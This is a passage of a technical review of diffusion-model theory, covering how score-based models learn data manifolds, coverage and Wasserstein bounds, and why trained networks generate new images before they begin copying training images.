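Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Generalization error bound for denoising score matching under relaxed manifold assumption*, allow the data themselves to lie off the manifold. They model each data point by drawing a point uniformly from a k-dimensional cube, mapping it into the full space with a smooth function g, and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every coordinate. The surface g traces may cross itself or have zero reach, and the density along it needs no lower bound.

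In this model, real data typically lie about σ√(D − k) from the surface, so only samples much farther out are suspicious.

The noise also gives the data a density in the full space, which makes total variation a useful distance. It bounds the error in the probability of every region, including the region far from the surface and the region close to training points. A small total variation therefore limits both hallucinations and copies, with no need to compare rates.

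Yakovlev and Puchkin's total variation bound is too weak to use this way at realistic sample sizes. If g has smoothness β, the bound scales as N^(−β/(6β+k)) times a power of D. For k = 10 and β = 2, that is D¹⁶ · N^(−1/11). With D = 3,072, it falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 10⁶¹⁴, even if we ignore the remaining factors.

They say their model covers data with well-separated clusters, but this is only approximately true, because g is continuous and must cross the gaps. If k = 1, two clusters are 0.5 apart and g moves at a speed of at most 10, then at least 5% of the clean points lie between the clusters. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would also generate samples in the gap.

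Yakovlev and Puchkin also object to the proofs behind the faster rates. They found that Oko and colleagues treat a small average difference between two losses as proof that the average squared difference is small. This inference can fail when the difference takes both signs. For example, a difference that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean zero but mean square 1. Yakovlev and Puchkin say that the mistake carries over to the papers by Tang and Yang and by Azangulov and colleagues, and that it makes the rates in all three papers incorrect.

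However, a gap in a proof does not show that its conclusion is false. For data without added noise, Yakovlev and Puchkin prove an inequality that controls the squared difference, which gives them a faster rate for the score. The current version of Azangulov and colleagues' paper states its own bound for this step in an appendix.

### What a faster rate rules out

A rate faster than N^(−1/k) is evidence against copying, because a model that only copies cannot attain it. We can turn this into a limit on the share of copies. Pair samples with data points as before, and suppose a sample lies within r of a training point. Then either its partner lies within r + s of that training point, or the two partners are more than s apart. This holds for any s > 0, so

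share of samples within r of a training point ≤ share of new data within r + s of one + W/s.

In the earlier example of 50,000 training points on a manifold of dimension 10, a new data point is typically 1.25 from its nearest training point, and only about 0.2% are within 0.6. If W = 0.1, choosing r = 0.1 and s = 0.5 shows that at most about 20% of samples are within 0.1 of a training point. If W = 1.25, the bound exceeds 100% for every useful choice of s, and the model could consist entirely of copies of training points.

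For this reason, a rate of N^(−1/k) or slower provides no evidence against copying. This applies to the results of De Bortoli and of Chakraborty and colleagues. When k is 1 or 2, which includes the circle, none of these rates for W provides evidence against copying, because the training set already approaches the data distribution at about N^(−1/2). In that case, Azangulov and colleagues use the empirical score as their estimator.

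A faster rate still permits some copying. With k = 10 and α = 2, the ratio of W to the spacing between training points falls as N^(−0.114), so halving the permitted share of copies takes about 430 times as many training points. A model that copies 1% of the time and is otherwise perfect has a W of about 0.01 in the example, so a small W does not protect the people whose photographs are copied.

The constants matter too. If the constant in the faster bound is ten times the constant for copying, the faster bound drops below the error of copying only when N exceeds about 6 × 10⁸. With a constant of D⁷, as in Azangulov and colleagues' version of the Tang and Yang bound, the crossover requires about 10²¹⁴ training points.

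### Do capacity arguments explain real networks?

The proofs of the faster rates assume that training finds the best fit, or nearly the best, within a limited class of networks. They need this limit because without it the best fit is the empirical score. With 50,000 training points, k = 10 and α = 2, the number of non-zero weights in Fu and colleagues' class is about 2,270 times a power of D. On their own, 2,270 weights would be far too few to store the 154 million pixel values of CIFAR-10, but a factor of just D² raises the count to about 20 billion. At realistic sizes, even the class in the theorem may therefore be large enough to memorise the training data.

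Marion and Wu argue that this kind of theory is unlikely to explain why diffusion models succeed in practice. Standard networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, and they begin to do so if trained long enough, so a shortage of weights can't be what keeps them from copying. The training process might prevent it, but a proof that starts from the best fit leaves that process out.

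They also doubt that measured distances between distributions can show whether a model has memorised its training images. Suppose one model outputs each training image once, and another draws the same number of images from the true distribution. Both sets consist of independent draws from the data distribution, so their distances from a separate test set have the same distribution. Measuring these distances therefore can't show that the second model is better, even though its W is zero.

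Chakraborty and colleagues generated training images with another network, BigGAN, leaving either 10 or 100 of its 128 inputs free to vary. Diffusion models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of these images came closer to held-out images when only 10 inputs were free, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard comparison of image features. This supports the claim that intrinsic dimension matters. But copies of the training images also approach the data distribution faster when the intrinsic dimension is small, so the result does not show that the models generalised.

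The theorems are easier to defend as results about what is attainable. Before them, it was unclear whether a denoising loss, which contains no information about the manifold except through the training points, could lead to the minimax rate. If the proofs hold, N examples contain enough information, a network of limited size can represent a good enough score, and minimising the usual loss within the right class finds it. Marion and Wu's objection does not affect these conclusions, but it means that we cannot apply the rates to a trained image model without showing that its training ends near such a solution, which the theorems do not show.

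## Learning the manifold before the distribution

To match the data distribution, a model must place its samples on the manifold and sample each part of the manifold as often as it occurs in the data. Finding the manifold is much easier, because at low noise its position affects the score far more than the density along it does. A model may therefore learn where the data lie, and generate new points there, well before it learns how often to sample each part.

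### How much score error each task tolerates

Li and colleagues compare the exact score with the score of the samples. Let b be the largest difference between the two anywhere in a bounded region that holds almost all the samples. Their theorem describes the limit as t goes to zero:

- If b grows more slowly than 1/t, the samples concentrate on the manifold.
- If b goes to zero, the samples follow the data distribution in the limit.
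- If b only stays bounded, the samples still end on the manifold, but they can follow any distribution with a continuously differentiable density there.

Comparing the density at a point x, at distance δ from the manifold, with the density at its projection shows why the manifold can be learned despite such large errors. With the exact score, the log-density falls by about δ²/(2t) from the projection to x. A score error of length b changes this fall by at most bδ. If b = c/t, the log-density still falls by at least about δ(δ − 2c)/(2t), which grows without limit as t goes to zero for every δ above 2c. The probability therefore ends up within 2c of the manifold, and c shrinks to zero if b grows more slowly than 1/t.

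A bounded error in the score can, however, change the density along the manifold. If we multiply the noised data density at each point by the ratio of another density to the true one, evaluated at the point's projection onto the manifold, the samples follow the other density. The score changes only by the gradient of the logarithm of that ratio, which stays bounded as t falls.

Suppose the data are uniform on the unit circle and t = 0.0001. An error of length 100 pointing outwards moves the crest of the density by only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. But an error of length at most 5 along the circle can change the uniform density to one proportional to exp(5 cos θ), which puts about 99.8% of the samples on the right half of the circle.

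Liao found the same 1/t threshold for a finite training set, where a network's score must differ from the empirical score by at least order 1/t before its samples can leave the training points. The two results are compatible because the true and empirical scores also differ by order 1/t between training points. A network can therefore be close enough to the true score to stay on the manifold while still differing enough from the empirical score to generate new points.

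The quantity b is hard to relate to training for two reasons, both of which Li and colleagues list as limitations. First, b describes the score of the finished samples, which generally differs from the network's output, and Li and colleagues do not track how errors accumulate during sampling. Second, b is a maximum, while training controls an average.

They trained a transformer on points spread unevenly around an ellipse and tuned it for the lowest test loss. They then ran random steps at t = 0.0001 until the distribution of the samples stopped changing. Even in this simple case, that distribution differed substantially from the distribution of the data.

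### Sampling evenly instead

Because the density is so hard to learn, a sampler can deliberately suppress it. Li and colleagues multiply the score by √t, or another small power of t, during random steps at a fixed noise level. If the score is a gradient, this multiplies the log-density by the same factor. With √t, the term that locates the manifold becomes δ²/(2√t), which still grows without limit as t approaches zero, while the density term shrinks to zero. The samples then spread evenly over the manifold, even when the score error is far too large to recover the data distribution. The paper extends this result to scores that are not gradients, assuming the samples settle into a distribution of a particular form.

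Suppose that t = 0.0001 and the data are three times as dense in one place as in another. After the change, the samples are only 3^0.01, or about 1.01, times as dense there. But the change also weakens the pull towards the manifold, so the typical displacement in each normal direction rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

On the ellipse, the modified sampler produced evenly spread samples. Li and colleagues also tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts, measuring variety by the average similarity between images made from the same prompt. For "Creative furniture", the similarity was 80.76 with the modified steps, 81.24 with ordinary random steps of the same kind, and 80.78 without either kind of step. The differences are small, and the test does not measure whether images are evenly spread over a manifold. An even spread also lacks fidelity in Marion and Wu's sense, because it makes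 rare images as common as typical ones.

### Random steps followed by a projection

Shen and colleagues study the tolerance for coarse scores when the training set is finite, with N samples. They split sampling at a fixed noise level t₀. Above t₀, the sampler takes random steps, and the network must come close to the lowest possible training loss, so it nearly matches the empirical score. This does little harm because, at high noise, the noised training set is hard to distinguish from the noised data distribution. For a fixed t₀, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls as 1/N, whatever the dimension k of the manifold.

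Below t₀, the sampler takes deterministic steps, and the network only has to estimate the normal part of the score. Each sample then moves almost straight to its nearest point on the manifold. The whole procedure approximates drawing a data point, adding noise of variance t₀, and projecting the result onto the manifold, a target the paper calls "smooth-then-project".

The target lies on the manifold but differs from the data distribution, because the noise also moves points along the manifold and the projection does not undo that movement. Shen and colleagues set t₀ to a quarter of a known lower bound on the reach, which gives t₀ = 0.25 for the unit circle. A density proportional to 1 + ½ cos θ then becomes 1 + 0.42 cos θ. Finer detail mostly disappears. A density with five peaks, 1 + ½ cos 5θ, becomes nearly uniform, at about 1 + 0.04 cos 5θ. More training data do not remove this error,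 because t₀ stays fixed.

### How finely the samples cover the manifold

Because the target differs from the data distribution, Shen and colleagues measure success by coverage. A distribution covers the data at radius r if every patch of radius r on the manifold has at least a fixed fraction c of its probability under the data distribution. A sample slightly off the manifold counts towards the patch that contains its projection.

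A training set cannot cover the data at radii much below N^(−1/k), because some patches of that size contain no training point. The model's coverage depends instead on the manifold's smoothness, β, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The density along the manifold must be bounded above and away from zero, but it need not be smooth. The table gives the theorem's rates for a million training points on a manifold of dimension 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

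| Smoothness β | Error in the manifold's position, N^(−β/k) | Error in the projection, N^(−β/(2k)) | Coverage radius, N^(−β/(4k)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.000016 | 0.0040 | 0.063 |

The training set covers the manifold at a resolution of 0.25, so the model's guaranteed coverage is coarser than the training set's for β = 2, the same for β = 4, and four times finer for β = 8.

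The manifold's position is by far the most accurate of the three, and the proof takes two square roots in deriving coverage. One is needed because two surfaces that nearly coincide can still tilt differently. A ripple of height ε with bounded curvature can have a slope of about √ε, so a point some distance away projects to a different place. The other is needed because the proof shows only that a sample travels slightly farther than the shortest distance to the manifold, and a slightly longer path allows a large sideways shift. For example, a straight path of length 1.01 can reach a plane at distance 1 about 0.14 to the side of the nearest point.

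This second loss appears avoidable. A step straight towards the manifold does not change a sample's nearest point on it, so only the error in the estimated projection can shift that point. If that error never exceeds ε, the shifts add up to at most a constant times ε · log(1/ε) under the paper's choice of final noise level. Up to logarithmic factors, the coverage radius would then be N^(−β/(2k)), and the model would cover the data more finely than the training set does whenever β is above 2. Shen and colleagues leave improving their exponent to future work.

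The theorem's bound on the projection error is misprinted. It compares t · score with the projection of x, but it should compare x + t · score, the usual expected clean point, with that projection, because t · score equals the estimated projection minus x in the paper's class of scores. At the point (1, 0) on the unit circle, the printed difference would be 1 even for a perfect score. The proof bounds the difference between the estimated and true projections, so only the theorem's statement needs correcting.

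### What coverage does not rule out

Coverage sets only a lower limit on the probability of a patch. A model that draws half its samples from the true distribution covers the data at every radius with c = ½, whether its other samples are copies of training points or pure noise. With c = 0.01, 99% of the samples could be copies or hallucinations. Coverage still rules out a model that only copies training points, if the radius is smaller than the spacing between them.

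We need the other half of the theorem to rule out frequent copying. It requires the model's distribution to be close to that of noised data points after the sampler's deterministic steps. Shen and colleagues measure this closeness with the squared Hellinger distance, which falls almost as fast as 1/N when the network is accurate above t₀. If the squared distance is 0.0001, the probabilities that the two distributions give to any region differ by at most 0.01. The noised data points do not depend on the particular training points, so copies could be common only if the deterministic steps concentrated samples around those training points.

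A small enough limit on sideways shifts prevents the sampler from moving most samples onto training points. With β = 8, a sample moves at most roughly 0.06 along the manifold, so only the few samples already that close to a training point could reach it. With β = 2, the limit is about 0.5, while the nearest training point is about 0.25 away. The bound then allows the sampler to move every sample onto a training point, and only the restrictions on the network prevent it.

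### Restrictions on the network

Those restrictions are severe. Below t₀, Shen and colleagues allow only scores of the form −∇η/t, where the function η satisfies

‖∇η(x)‖² = 2η(x).

Half the squared distance to a surface satisfies this equation, and its gradient at x is x minus the projection of x onto the surface. Under the paper's other conditions, each allowed η corresponds to a smooth k-dimensional surface through all the training points, and near those points the score points straight towards this surface. Training therefore only has to choose a surface, and no score in the class copies the training data.

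To set up the class, we must know the dimension k, a lower bound on the reach, and the manifold's tangent directions at every training point to within 18 degrees. Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, object that this setup builds the projection into the class of scores instead of deriving it from training.

The condition on the training loss looks much weaker. The average loss over each training point's neighbours must be within C/t of the best in the class, for some constant C. On a flat manifold, the score that leads straight to the manifold has a loss of k/t, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of D/t. With C = D − k, the zero network would meet this condition if it belonged to the class. The result therefore depends mostly on which networks the class allows. The empirical score has a loss close to zero at low noise, so a network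 outside the class could reduce its loss far below k/t by copying it.

The loss condition is stricter than ordinary training in two ways. It must hold around each training point, not just on average over the training set. It must also hold at very low noise, because a loss within C/t of the best determines the surface only to within about √t. For the stated accuracy, the proof requires noise variances near N^(−2β/k), which is about 0.000016 in the example with β = 4.

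### The coverage constant in high dimensions

In the theorem, t₀ is a constant that depends only on the manifold, but noise moves points farther as the number of normal directions grows. For a manifold of reach 1, t₀ = 0.25. With 100 normal directions, noised points then typically lie at a distance of 5 from the manifold. Every score in the class is zero at points more than half the reach from every training point, so the deterministic steps leave almost all the samples where they are.

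For the circle in the plane, about 30% of the noised points are already more than 0.5 from the circle. The proof of coverage assumes that the deterministic steps bring almost every noised point close to the manifold, which is false for this class. The coverage bound still holds because it only uses the points that start near the manifold, but the claim that the samples lie near the manifold fails.

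The fraction c therefore becomes tiny in high dimensions. One of its factors is the probability that the normal part of the noise is shorter than half the radius of a tube that must be narrower than the reach. When the reach is 1, this probability is at most about 0.68 with one normal direction, 10⁻⁸⁰ with 100, and 10⁻⁴⁶⁴⁰ with the 3,042 normal directions of a 32 by 32 colour picture with k = 30. Another factor is 1/6^k, which is about one in 60 million for k = 10.

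The constant also shrinks as N grows, contrary to the theorem. The proof counts only points that the noise moved less than about r/12 along the manifold, where r is the coverage radius. For β = 8 in the table, this restriction contributes a further factor of about 10⁻²⁴. According to a remark after the proof, the limit can stay fixed, but that contradicts its definition. The proof looks repairable, because it leaves out the points that the noise carries into a patch from outside.

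The dependence on D is harder to remove, because t₀ must be small for one stage and large for the other. With 100 normal directions, at least half of the noised points lie within 0.5 of the manifold only if t₀ is at most about 0.0025. But the random stage follows the empirical score, so t₀ must also be above the collapse time. By the formula for a flat manifold with variance 1 in each of 10 directions, this takes about 3,000 training points for t₀ = 0.25 and about 10¹³ for t₀ = 0.0025.

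The Hellinger guarantee also has large constants. The bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence contains the factor 2^(D/2) · exp(17R²/(2t₀)), where R is the radius of a ball that contains the data. For the unit circle in the plane this factor is about 10¹⁵, so the bound is uninformative until N exceeds that. The factor 2^(D/2) is probably an artefact of the proof. If we place the same circle in a higher-dimensional space, the noise in the added dimensions is the same for the data and the training set, so the divergence does not change.

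### Alignment during training

Shen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks learn the manifold first. Their data were 5 by 5 rotation matrices, which form a manifold of dimension k = 10 in a space of D = 25 dimensions. They trained networks of different sizes on between 50 and 1,000 matrices. During training they recorded the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned score and the direction to the nearest rotation matrix.

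The alignment rose quickly and levelled off early, and the samples quickly moved closer to the manifold. Copying was rare at first and became common only later, in the settings that favoured it. Between these two changes, the samples were close to the manifold and mostly new.

We would expect the early rise from the loss. At low noise, a network that outputs zero has a loss of about 25/t. Learning the 15 normal directions removes 15/t of it, and any network that lowers its loss must learn most of this part. The measurements support the order of learning but do not test the theorem, because the networks were not limited to the theorem's restricted class of scores, and the sampler took random steps at 16 noise levels, without a deterministic stage.

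High alignment is also weak evidence against copying when k is far below D. At a noised training point, a score that points exactly back to the original point has an alignment of about √((D − k)/D). This is 0.77 for the rotation matrices, so copying would be detectable there. For a small colour picture with k = 30 it is 0.995, so a network that copied perfectly would look almost perfectly aligned with the manifold.

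Shen and colleagues projected each generated matrix onto the rotation matrices, then counted the result as a copy if its squared distance to the nearest training matrix was less than half its squared distance to the second nearest. This threshold is looser than the one-third rule for CIFAR-10.

### Changing only the last steps

A sampler can also be designed for the smooth-then-project target without a restricted network. *Resolving Memorization in Empirical Diffusion Model for Manifold Data in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the empirical score. According to Chen and Slepčev, its method changes the last part of deterministic sampling to suppress drift along the manifold towards training points.

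With that drift removed, a sample moves towards the manifold and roughly keeps the position along it that it had when the drift was removed. The sampler must therefore remove the drift before it reaches the collapse time, or the sample will already be close to a training point. It must also distinguish the normal directions from the tangential ones, which requires enough nearby training points to estimate the manifold's local orientation.

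### Training a network to project

Chen and Slepčev argue that a good training objective should give better models the more accurately we minimise it, which is not true of the usual diffusion loss. They replace the score with a map T that should send every point near the manifold to its projection. Their loss penalises T in four ways:

- T should leave each training point where it is.
- T should be constant along the straight line from x to T(x).
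- T(x) should lie within a small tolerance of the manifold. In practice, the nearest training point to x stands in for the manifold.
- T should not move any point farther than R, the radius of the noise.

The penalty for breaking the second rule is ‖DT(x)(T(x) − x)‖², where DT is the matrix of partial derivatives of T. The map that leaves every point where it is also satisfies the first two rules, so the third is needed to exclude it. The fourth excludes projections that don't meet the manifold at a right angle. Chen and Slepčev left the fourth rule out of their experiments because the learned maps were already close to perpendicular.

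They prove that, for a known manifold, the projection is the only smooth map with zero loss when R is less than a third of the reach and the tolerance is small enough. They do not have to specify k, and different parts of the data can have different dimensions.

Copying the training points gives a high loss because a smooth map cannot jump from one to the next. Suppose T sends each point to the nearer of two training points a distance d apart, except in a short interval of width w around the midpoint, where it moves linearly from one to the other. On the line between them, the second penalty adds up to about d⁴/(12w), which grows without limit as w shrinks, whereas the same penalty is zero for the projection.

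With a finite training set, every smooth map that minimises the loss outputs a whole k-dimensional surface, so it cannot return only training points. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest training point. The theorem shows that the learned surface lies within a constant times h²/R of the manifold. The bound scales with h² because a gently curved surface that shares points with the manifold can depart only slightly from it between those points. For example, the straight lines between eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle depart from it by at most h²/2.

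For fixed R, the error is about N^(−2/k), ignoring logarithms. This matches the rate of Shen and colleagues for β = 2, but it does not improve for smoother manifolds. The theorem also requires h to be a small fraction of R, and R a small fraction of the reach. In the earlier example of a million points on a 10-dimensional manifold, h is about 0.25, so the reach would have to be much larger than 1. The proof is in a companion paper by Slepčev and Ullrich that is still in preparation.

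The theorem applies to a loss that covers every point near the training set. In practice, training evaluates the loss at only a finite number of noised points. A flexible enough network could map each of these to its nearest training point. Its output could stay constant around each noised point and change only in between, which would make all four penalties zero. Using fresh noised points throughout training would make this much harder, but the guarantee against copying does not cover the loss a network actually minimises.

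Training also depends on where it starts, so Chen and Slepčev first train the network on a simpler loss, which alone would lead to copying, and then switch to the full loss. They criticise diffusion models for working well only in a particular training regime, but their own method also needs a carefully chosen training procedure.

### From projection to distribution

Chen and Slepčev generate a sample by adding noise of radius at most R to a training point and applying the learned map. This is the smooth-then-project recipe again, with the training set in place of the data. Even with unlimited data and a perfect projection, the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the data is about (k/D) · R². The factor k/D appears because only that fraction of the noise's squared length lies along the manifold. The noise variance t is about R²/D, so the error is about kt.

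This result controls the samples on both sides, whereas coverage only sets a minimum for each patch. For k of at least 3, the version for N training points bounds the Wasserstein distance by three terms, apart from logarithms and the error from generating finitely many samples:

N^(−1/2) · R^(1 − k/2) + R² + projection error.

A larger R fills the gaps between training points better but blurs the density more. If the projection error is negligible, the best R is about N^(−1/(k+2)), and the bound scales as N^(−2/(k+2)), which is faster than the N^(−1/k) rate for copying. With k = 10 and a million training points, the two rates give 0.10 and 0.25, again ignoring constants. But a map that returns the nearest training point has a projection error of about N^(−1/k), so the faster rate requires a map that does not copy. The Wasserstein theorem takes the projection error as given and does not prove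 that training makes it small.

### Experiments with learned projections

Chen and Slepčev trained a projection network and a diffusion model on 40 points from the unit circle. When they ended diffusion sampling at t = 0.001, the samples strayed from the circle. At t = 0.000001, the samples lay closer to it but clustered around the training points. The projection network, with noise of radius 0.7, produced samples on the circle with almost no clustering.

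They repeated the comparison with 30 images of 8 by 8 pixels, each a brightness gradient pointing in a different direction. The projection network found the manifold within about 2,000 passes through the training data, and copying stayed close to zero over 5,000 passes. The diffusion model needed about 30,000 passes to get equally close to the manifold, and copying then rose rapidly. The numbers of passes are not directly comparable because the two models are trained with different losses. The images lie on a perfect circle in a plane, so this manifold is much simpler than Farghly and colleagues' curve of bright spots.

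In the most encouraging result, Chen and Slepčev placed tori (products of circles) of dimension k = 1 to 5 in a space of 256 dimensions and added noise with a radius between 7 and 16, far beyond the reach of 1. The networks located the manifold to within 0.02 on average, and for k from 2 to 5 they did better than in a space of only 2k dimensions. As in the earlier example of a circle in 101 dimensions, most of the noise lay in extra directions that do not change the nearest point. A network can therefore learn to project from well outside the tube that the theorems require, at least when the extra directions are this simple.

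The number of training points needed for an error below 0.02 grew roughly as 9 · 3.6^k, from 30 for a circle (k = 1) to 4,829 for k = 5. If the pattern continued, k = 10 would need about 3 million points and k = 30 about 4 × 10¹⁷.

On a two-dimensional torus with an uneven density, the generated samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.099 from true samples, compared with 0.192 for the 480 training points. A model that copied every training point equally often could not have done better than 0.192, so the network must have filled some of the gaps between training points.

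Chen and Slepčev also trained a chain of projection networks, each for a smaller noise level than the last, on 10,000 handwritten digits. They measured copying by how much more often generated samples fall close to training images than new real images do. The ordinary diffusion model scored zero in all five runs, but only because its samples were farther from the training images than real digits are. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model generates new digits or that its samples are off the manifold. Since the diffusion model did not copy on this dataset, the comparison cannot show that learning the projection prevents copying on real images.

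## What keeps trained networks away from the copying solution

Shen and colleagues' restricted class of scores and Chen and Slepčev's loss both rule out copying by design. The ordinary denoising loss, however, is minimised exactly by the empirical score, which copies the training data. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* calculates how much copying lowers the training loss. At each noise level, the loss of the true score exceeds that of the empirical score by the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over noised training points. For data in well-separated clusters that fill the space, this gap is at least of order D/t at low noise unless the training set is exponentially large in D. On a flat k-dimensional manifold, the gap is about k/t, because the two scores agree in the normal directions.

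A network trained on this loss generates new samples only if something stops it from making this gain. For those samples to stay on the manifold, whatever stops it must also leave intact the component of the score normal to the manifold.

### Copying takes longer to learn from more examples

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their main network was a U-Net with about 4 million parameters. A U-Net is a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 samples, counted how many were copies of training images, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to held-out faces.

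Sample quality, measured by FID, levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300N steps, where N is the number of training faces. That is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and almost 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, no sample counted as a copy. The two times coincide at N ≈ 330, so with fewer faces, copying starts before quality has levelled off. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both times.

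To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simple two-layer network:

s(x) = A · φ(Wx/√D) / √p.

Here W is a fixed random p × D matrix, φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh, and training adjusts only the matrix A. The loss is quadratic in A, so gradient descent splits into independent directions, and the error in each direction shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. When p is much larger than N, and N much larger than D, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two groups. About D of them are of order p/D, regardless of the training set's size, and roughly N others are of order p/N. The network therefore learns the directions in the first group about N/D times faster than those in the second, up to factors that depend on the noise level. Learning the first group brings the network close to the true score, while learning the second makes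 it fit the individual training points.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear law independently. They explain it with kernel regression, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Only 1/N of the noised training set's probability lies around any one training point, so the pull towards that point affects only 1/N of the loss, and training learns it correspondingly slowly. They prove that learning these pulls takes a time of at least

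constant · N / t^(ν/2),

where ν depends on the network's smoothness and is 1 for wide ReLU networks and 2 for random features. The bound grows without limit as the noise falls. However long such a network trains, there is thus a noise level below which it has not learned the pull towards single training points. Liao's theorem requires an error of this kind, one that persists down to zero noise, before a sampler can generate anything new.

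When data lie on a manifold, the true score already includes the pull normal to the manifold, so the slow part of training changes only the pull along it. Stopping training early should then spread samples along the manifold, provided the network has learned the normal pull by then. Shen and colleagues' alignment measurements suggest that networks do learn it early. The random-feature analysis cannot confirm this, because its data are Gaussian in all D dimensions and do not lie on a lower-dimensional manifold.

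Favero and colleagues trained networks with about 500 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. With 16,384 training images, stopping just before copying began gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a low FID means that the samples' image features have a similar mean and covariance to those of real images, not that the samples lie close to the data manifold. The linear law also held when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and when they trained a diffusion model on text.

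### New samples that break the rules

Favero and colleagues used an artificial grammar to test exactly whether new samples are valid. In one version, three levels of random rules generate strings of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. Only 262,144 of the 4.3 billion possible strings obey the rules, and a program can check any string. The valid strings stand in for the data manifold.

Learning all the rules takes about 4,096 examples. With 16,384 training strings, the share of invalid samples fell below 15% well before copying began, but with 256 or 1,024 it fell only when the network started to copy. In a deeper grammar that needed about 10,000 examples, a network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels of rules but never the top two, so the samples it produced before it began copying were correct locally but not globally.

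A larger training set therefore delays copying and makes more of the rules learnable. Stopping training early avoids copying but doesn't make more of the rules learnable. With too few training examples, the generated samples are new mainly because they break the rules.

### Is it just repetition?

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the linear law still held when every step used the whole training set, so that each image contributed to every step. They therefore reject the simpler explanation that a network needs proportionally more steps to copy images from a larger training set because it sees each one less often. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps before copying was almost the same for small batches and for the whole training set.

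On CIFAR-10, however, Marion and Wu found that copying began after proportionally fewer steps when they raised the batch size from 16 to 128 images. Together with the linear law, this means that copying began after a fixed number of passes through the training set, as the repetition explanation predicts. The optimiser may explain why this result differs from the full-batch comparison by Favero and colleagues, which used plain gradient descent. Marion and Wu used Adam, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. The disagreement matters because anyone who wants to stop training before copying begins needs to know whether to count steps or passes.

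### Large steps cannot settle in a sharp minimum

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training moves away from the minimum. A large learning rate therefore prevents training from settling at sharp minima.

In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) apply this to a two-layer ReLU network and one-dimensional data. They show that at a minimum where training can settle and the loss is very low, a weighted version of the score's total change of slope, similar to the quantity in Chen's smoothing result, is at most about 1/(2η). The empirical score reverses direction between every pair of neighbouring training points, so at low noise its total change of slope is far above this limit. If η exceeds a threshold proportional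 to t, the network's score cannot come arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

The theorem excludes the exact empirical score but allows a score that is practically indistinguishable from it. The guaranteed minimum difference between the two is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the largest weight the network may use. If weights of order 1/t³ are allowed, as Wu and colleagues suggest, this minimum shrinks as t¹⁰, which is 10⁻⁴⁰ at t = 0.0001.

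The effect is much larger in the experiments. Wu and colleagues trained networks on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. With a learning rate of 0.05, the samples fell close to the training points, but with a learning rate of 2 they roughly followed a Gaussian fitted to the training set. At a very large learning rate, the network can learn only a linear score, and the best linear score generates this fitted Gaussian.

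In that experiment the data were Gaussian, so the smoothest answer was also close to the right one. On a flat manifold, it would at least keep samples on the manifold, since a Gaussian fitted to points on a plane has no variance perpendicular to the plane. On a curved manifold, it can put most samples off the manifold. For example, the Gaussian fitted to uniform data on the unit circle has variance ½ in each coordinate and puts only about 7% of its samples within 0.05 of the circle. Large learning rates thus move samples away from training points, but whether the samples stay on the manifold depends on its shape. Wu and colleagues say their results do not guarantee better samples.

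Errors introduced after training raise the same issue, because almost any error disturbs a copy but only some leave a good sample. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) randomly perturbs the weights of a trained generator. Ordinary Gaussian perturbations reduce copying but can also spoil the fit. Perturbations that follow the shape of the loss reduce copying with less damage to the fit.

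Noise in the training target is a more doubtful explanation. Vastola (2025) proposed that this noise helps to fill the gaps between training points. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a test by Bertrand and colleagues (2025) in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Bertrand's group replaced the random target with its exact average over the training set, and their image models generalised as well as before or better.

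### Too few parameters to store the training set

A small network may be unable to copy its training data, however long it trains. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves that a network needs to grow with the number of training examples, N, to represent the empirical score, whereas a compact network can represent the true score.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, ask how small is small enough. Their data come from K Gaussian clusters with variance v in each direction, and their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M adjustable clusters. With M = K it can match the true distribution, and with M = N it can store every training point. In between, it could store M of the training points and ignore the rest. Here the loss is the squared error in the estimated clean point. At noise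 variance t, the true denoiser exceeds the lowest possible training loss by about

D · v · t/(v + t),

while storing M points exceeds it by between one and two times

(1 − M/N) · D · v.

Buchanan and colleagues propose that a trained model starts copying when storing the training points gives the lower loss, averaged over noise levels. This predicts that the switch to copying happens when M reaches a fixed fraction of N. In their experiments, at least half the samples were copies once M reached about 0.8N, and a formula based on the two losses located the switch to within one or two clusters. They chose the formula's weighting of noise levels to fit the trained models, so the theory predicts that the switch point is proportional to N, but it does not predict the value 0.8.

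Below the switch, the trained models performed almost as well on new data as the true denoiser, so they had learned the distribution, not just avoided copying. However, the model class contained the true distribution, so a simple correct solution was available. The same pattern appeared with silhouettes of clothing in random colours, where the images that share a silhouette form a low-dimensional flat piece of the data. Buchanan and colleagues did not measure how far the samples lay from those pieces.

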